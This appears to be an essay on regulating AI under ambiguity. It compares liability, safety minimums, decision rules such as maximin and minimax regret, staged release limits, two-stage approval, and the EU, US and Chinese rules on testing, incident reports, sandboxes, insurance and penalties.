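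In these examples, liability falls short because some injurers escape paying. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) showed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, the working paper behind their 1990 article, that a safety rule can help even when every victim sues and every firm can pay. Under negligence, firms that are very unsure of the court's standard take too little care, and a safety rule can correct this.

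Suppose a developer thinks a court is equally likely to require care of 2 or 10, and so spends 2.54. Parliament then sets a legal minimum of 3. No court will accept less than the law requires, so the developer rules out the standard of 2 and expects the court to require 10. Meeting that standard would cost more than being liable, so the developer spends 4, as it would under strict liability. This is the efficient level of care, even though the legal minimum is lower. Kolstad and his co-authors find in general that the minimum should be lower than efficient care, provided there is some chance that the court's standard falls at that level. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, later added a mild assumption that the argument needed.

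It also depends on the developer interpreting the minimum correctly. If the developer thought a lenient court would now accept whatever the law required, it would spend 3. And where firms are already too careful, a higher minimum makes them even more careful. Kolstad and colleagues cited genetic engineering as a case where courts' standards would be very uncertain. They thought this uncertainty might explain why governments tend to regulate new harms in advance and leave familiar ones, such as car accidents, to liability.

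### One level of damages for different firms

Ambiguity also makes it harder to set damages. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo argue that no single level suits all firms when their managers have different attitudes to uncertainty. If some managers take too much care and others too little, raising damages helps correct the second group but makes the first even more overcautious.

The same is true of firms with different beliefs. Under strict liability, a maxmin developer spends too much on care with set A, where it doesn't know the size of the danger, and too little with set B, where it doesn't know how much precautions can help. Correcting the two would require opposite changes in damages. A legal minimum of 4 raises only the second developer's spending on care, and the regulator doesn't need to know which developer is which.

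A single minimum level of care suits firms poorly when precautions cost some of them more than others. In Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo's example, one firm should take a care level of 2.18 and another 1.66, but a regulator that knows only the average cost sets 1.86 for both. They conclude that using regulation and liability together can work better than either alone when managers differ enough.

They also call for clearer penalties, partly because voters may dislike the alternative of lowering penalties for polluters. However, their risk-loving manager, who already spends too little on precaution, would spend slightly less if the ambiguity went away.

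### When the regulator has no probabilities either

In Shavell's model, the regulator may know something that firms do not. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) asks what a regulator should do when it cannot assign a probability to the harm.

A regulator sometimes doesn't need to know the probability of harm. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it whatever the odds. This reasoning, called breakeven analysis, doesn't work when the range of benefits includes values below the cost, as it does for most precautions against AI catastrophes. The regulator could wait for better data, but people may die in the meantime, and without probabilities it can't work out whether the delay is worthwhile. Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat every outcome as equally likely,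 since a regulator that knows nothing about the odds has no reason to think them equal.

The remaining approach is worst-case reasoning, which picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein calls this rule maximin, and it is equivalent to maxmin with a belief set that includes every possible probability. The philosopher John Rawls thought it reasonable when three conditions hold: the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for threats such as climate change, and added that the threat must be realistic.

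Sunstein rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk, because that complaint presupposes known probabilities and here they are unknown. He is more troubled by the second condition, that people care little about what they would give up for safety. If they would give up almost nothing, everyone agrees to the precaution and the principle is trivial. In real disputes, people would have to give up things they care a great deal about. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate large gains in health and income.

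Precautions can have worst cases of their own. A strict rule on genetically modified crops might deprive very poor people of cheap food. Keeping a model off the market can leave people unprotected, as in the earlier example of software flaws. If both the technology and the precaution could end in disaster, the regulator can't choose between them just by trying to avoid the worst case.

Sunstein advises regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by guarding against it. Suppose allowing a technology could bring a country $2 billion a year at best and lose it $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, which seems foolish when $10 million is a small loss for a country. Maximin would look sensible if the worst case were a pandemic and the precaution were a filter costing a few million dollars. In the earlier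 *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions.

These questions can be answered without probabilities, and the answers may be enough to decide on cheap safeguards. They help less in deciding whether to allow a release that offers very large benefits but might cause a catastrophe, because the answer to both is then "a great deal".

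### Choosing the smaller regret

Another rule, minimax regret, directly accounts for the benefits lost through excessive caution. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy the regulator could have chosen knowing the truth. The regulator chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose a model would bring in 11 and the developer will spend 4 on care. At that level of care, the two estimates in set A are a 10% and a 30% chance of a harm of 25. The regulator can allow the release or refuse it.

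| Policy | Result if the chance is 10% | Result if the chance is 30% | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

Maxmin refuses, giving up a possible gain of 4.5 to avoid a possible loss of 0.5. Minimax regret allows the release.

Using minimax regret can amount to assigning probabilities. With only two policies and two estimates, it always selects the same policy as treating both estimates as equally likely, which is the assumption that Sunstein calls arbitrary. Like maxmin, it is also sensitive to extreme estimates. If the regulator added an estimate of 90%, allowing the release could lose 15.5, and minimax regret would mean refusing it.

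Under this rule, adding an option that the regulator won't choose can also reverse its choice between the other two. Suppose the regulator could also pay for a crash programme of defences, which would gain 5 if the chance of harm is 30% and lose 5 if it is 10%. The regulator won't choose the programme, because its regret could be as high as 9.5. But adding the programme as an option raises the largest regret from allowing the release to 5.5 and from refusing it to 5, so the regulator now refuses the release instead of allowing it.

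Minimax regret is more attractive when the regulator can choose the scale of a release. If benefits, costs and harm are all proportional to the number of users, and the loss in the bad case is 0.5, giving 90% of customers access minimizes the largest regret. If that loss were 1,000, the best share would be about 0.4%. Maxmin would refuse everyone in both cases. A regulator worried about both wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing a release therefore has a reason to permit a limited one, though this calculation doesn't show when to expand it.

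### A limit that moves with the evidence

The 2025 version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, models the expansion of a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. A company decides how far to expand it, for instance how many people may use it, and cannot reverse the expansion. Both the company and the regulator learn along the way, but the company learns at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, perhaps because other people would suffer part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how much risk it will accept, so it judges each policy by its worst result across all the possibilities.

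The best policy in this sense is a limit with no tax or subsidy on expansion below it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop expanding if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It raises or lowers the limit as it learns more.

The proof has two steps. First, no policy can guarantee more than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because the company might turn out to know nothing extra. Second, the limit guarantees at least that much. If the company expands to the limit, the result is the same as if the regulator were running the technology. If the company stops earlier, it must have learned something discouraging. Since the company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, a regulator with the same information would have wanted to stop too.

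A tax on expansion would weaken this guarantee, because a company whose goals exactly matched the regulator's might stop too soon to avoid the tax. A subsidy causes the opposite problem by encouraging the company to continue after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that some financial regulators made this mistake when they began promoting the firms in their regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products on a limited number of customers under relaxed rules.

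The hard limit protects against "weak optimism", in which a company reasons correctly from experience but has a lower standard of proof than the regulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company starts with a 20% estimate of the chance that its technology is harmful. The estimate falls to 18% after one expansion without an accident and to 16% after another. Each time, it is just low enough for the company to continue, while the regulator would have wanted 10%. A harmful technology can then spread widely before anyone finds out that it is harmful.

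A small difference between the company's and the regulator's attitudes to risk can make the regulator's worst result much worse. In one example, the regulator's aversion to risk is 2 on a standard scale, and the company pays a tax in proportion to the scale of its technology. As the technology becomes more powerful, the regulator's worst result levels off if the company's aversion is 1.6, but keeps getting worse without limit if it is 1.4.

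Some doubt that liability can do the same job as regulation. Courts can make payment depend on whether a technology was harmful only if someone has developed it far enough to find out. If the technology could be catastrophic, regulation is meant to prevent that development. This objection is strong for risks such as engineered pandemics, but weak for lesser harms such as deleted files.

However, the model leaves out the hardest part of the regulator's problem. The regulator needs a probability of danger to set the limit, and the model assumes it already has one, which the company shares at the start. The regulator also knows how to interpret its own evidence, and the ambiguity concerns the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that their results concern the form of regulation and that officials can set limits too tightly or too loosely. They also assume that the company is never more cautious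 than the regulator and that the regulator can enforce the limit.

Under this approach, an AI regulator would decide how many people or which kinds of organisation may use a new model, and would expand access when the evidence justified it. The developer could stop earlier without penalty. Months without a disaster would count as evidence only as much as they changed the regulator's own estimate. A developer would need permission for full release before publishing a model's weights, because it can't limit how many people copy them. In the staged releases that companies run now, the developer decides when to expand access, and it requires less proof than a regulator would.

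The policy would be easiest to run for drugs, where each additional patient in a trial provides similar evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo place AI among the "opaque" technologies, for which nobody is sure what they will learn from the next test. A regulator of such a technology has to fund its own research, or it will have no evidence for adjusting its limit.

### Testing and then deciding again

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop the assumption that developers and society start with the same probability of harm. In their model, developers are more optimistic than society about the harm an algorithm may do, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is.

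A tax on harm can fail to stop a developer that underestimates the harm, even if the tax exactly equals the damage. Suppose a release would bring in 10, society expects it to do harm of 12, and the developer expects harm of 6. The developer expects to pay 6 in tax, so it releases. Doubling the tax would stop it, but would also stop another developer that correctly expected its model to bring in 10 and do harm of 8. Strict liability has the same weakness because the amount the developer pays also depends on harm that hasn't happened when it decides whether to release.

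They recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release the algorithm immediately or must test it on a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator permits a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. In the example, the harm from full release is equally likely to be 2 or 22. If the test would show which, the regulator can expect a gain of about 4, because half the time it allows a release worth 8 and otherwise orders withdrawal. Releasing without the test would lose 2 on average.

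Small tests can be worth running in their model because the first users provide the most information. Under one plausible setting of the model, if 10,000 users were enough to settle the question, 100 users would have a 10% chance of settling it. This assumption about early users may be realistic for fraud or manipulation, but a test on 100 honest users would reveal little about what a terrorist could do with the AI model. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company voluntarily running such a test.

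In an earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) gave liability a larger role. They found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm. The change matters less for policy than it might seem, because in the main model of the 2026 version the developer decides how widely to release and spends nothing on care. Liability remains useful for precautions that a regulator cannot see when approving a release, such as how carefully staff monitor the AI system afterwards.

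The two-stage policy also assumes that society's beliefs are correct. If the public overestimates or underestimates the danger of a model, the regulator will act on that mistake.

### The case for waiting

Some economists and lawyers would prefer that the government write few rules for now. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that the EU and the United States have borrowed their approach from risk management, which works when engineers know what can go wrong. Generative AI adapts to its users and operates inside social systems that nobody fully understands, so some outcomes are unknowable and no rule can prevent them. Howell would accept some harm while society learns, and she prefers rules for particular uses, compensation for victims, and insurance. Dickinson's complaint that laws written for one technology tend to be brittle supports the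 same conclusion.

There is also an economic argument for delaying regulation. Franzoni (2019), in *Legal Change in the Face of Risk Averse Subjects*, notes that it is better to delay a law when precautions are hard to reverse and more information is coming. If a rule made every developer build expensive protections against the wrong threat, nobody could recover the money.

A regulator doesn't need a list of what might go wrong to require developers to look for failures and report the ones they find, though Howell is right that it can't ban a failure it hasn't imagined. The proposed alternative, redress, also works less well for catastrophes because it requires a defendant who can pay, and insurers have been excluding AI from their policies since Howell wrote.

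If lawmakers wait, companies also face uncertainty, because they have to guess what the law will eventually be, and insurers rarely cover losses from legal change. Franzoni proposes that lawmakers commit to reducing the losses of whoever fares worst. The standard should be slightly lower than a cost-benefit comparison would suggest if precautions turn out to be unexpectedly expensive, and slightly stricter if the danger turns out to be unexpectedly high, to protect the victims. A small departure from the ideal standard wastes very little and gives both companies and potential victims some insurance against bad news. When their needs conflict, the adjustment should favour whichever side is less able to bear more risk.

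*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues more broadly for acting early and revising often. It recommends that regulators of new technologies schedule reviews from the start and use scenarios to prepare for extreme outcomes. It also warns that companies and users will react to rules, for instance by evading them, so governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it. Acting early and revising often answers Dickinson's complaint, provided that legislators actually revise their laws. It doesn't help when a precaution is hard to undo, and the argument for delay remains good in those cases.

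### What the rules in force do about ambiguity

The main rules in late 2026 differ in whether they reduce ambiguity by producing evidence or only move it from one party to another.

| Instrument | European Union | US states | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave | California: large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a frontier model | Security assessment and registration before the launch of public services that could influence opinion |
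| Incident reports | Serious incidents, without undue delay | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious cybersecurity incidents, within hours |
| Staged access | National sandboxes under the AI Act | Voluntary sandboxes in Utah and Texas | Registration applies to public services, not to internal use |
| Compulsory insurance | None specific to AI models | None for frontier models; $5 million of cover or equivalent to test driverless cars in California | None for AI models; 5 million yuan per vehicle to test self-driving cars |
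| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for general-purpose models | California: up to $1 million per violation | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |

Testing before release can produce evidence about the danger itself, but it works better for some questions than others. For example, it is easier to test whether a model has the knowledge needed to make a pathogen than to test how many people would try to make one. A developer that doubts whether its precautions work would learn most from tests of its safeguards, but a rule that covers only a model's capabilities would not require those tests. Chinese assessments focus on whether a service produces prohibited content, so they resolve little of the ambiguity about catastrophes.

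China requires permission before many public launches. The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but the European Commission can order a model's withdrawal later. California's law on frontier models provides for neither prior approval nor ordered withdrawal. None of these systems matches the two-stage approval that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

Incident reports help most with harms that are common enough to count. If one developer records no serious incident in 100,000 uses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, by a standard statistical bound. If ten developers pool such records, the bound falls to about 3 in a million, as long as their models are similar and nobody has hidden an incident. California asks for the date of an incident, a description and the reason it qualifies, but not for the number of uses, which this calculation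 requires. Other developers can learn about a new kind of failure from its reports, but not how likely it is. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which speeds up the warning, but it doesn't ask for the number of uses either.

Staged access reduces ambiguity while limiting the harm that learning may cause. The EU's sandboxes come closest to Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith is exempt from fines but still has to compensate anyone it injures, so liability still encourages care inside the sandbox. But a company can avoid the limit by staying out of the sandbox. For the most capable models, only the developer decides how many people get access in the first week.

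Penalties address a different kind of ambiguity, about what a developer will pay if it takes too little care. A developer that knows the fine for skipping a test doesn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to see that it should run the test. But the fine must be larger than the cost of taking care. A developer with no other reason to spend $4 million on care would rather pay California's maximum of $1 million. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $8 million. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion. These figures are ceilings, however, and a developer still has to guess what an authority would actually charge. A published scale of fines would be closer to what Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo want.

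Compulsory insurance mainly transfers ambiguity to insurers. It reduces ambiguity only if insurers inspect developers and share what they learn from claims. California and China require insurance for tests of self-driving cars, where crashes cause losses of a familiar size and insurers can draw on a century of motor claims. A law could require the same of frontier AI developers. But if insurers continued to refuse to cover them, developers could not comply, and a law intended to price the risk would in effect ban frontier development.
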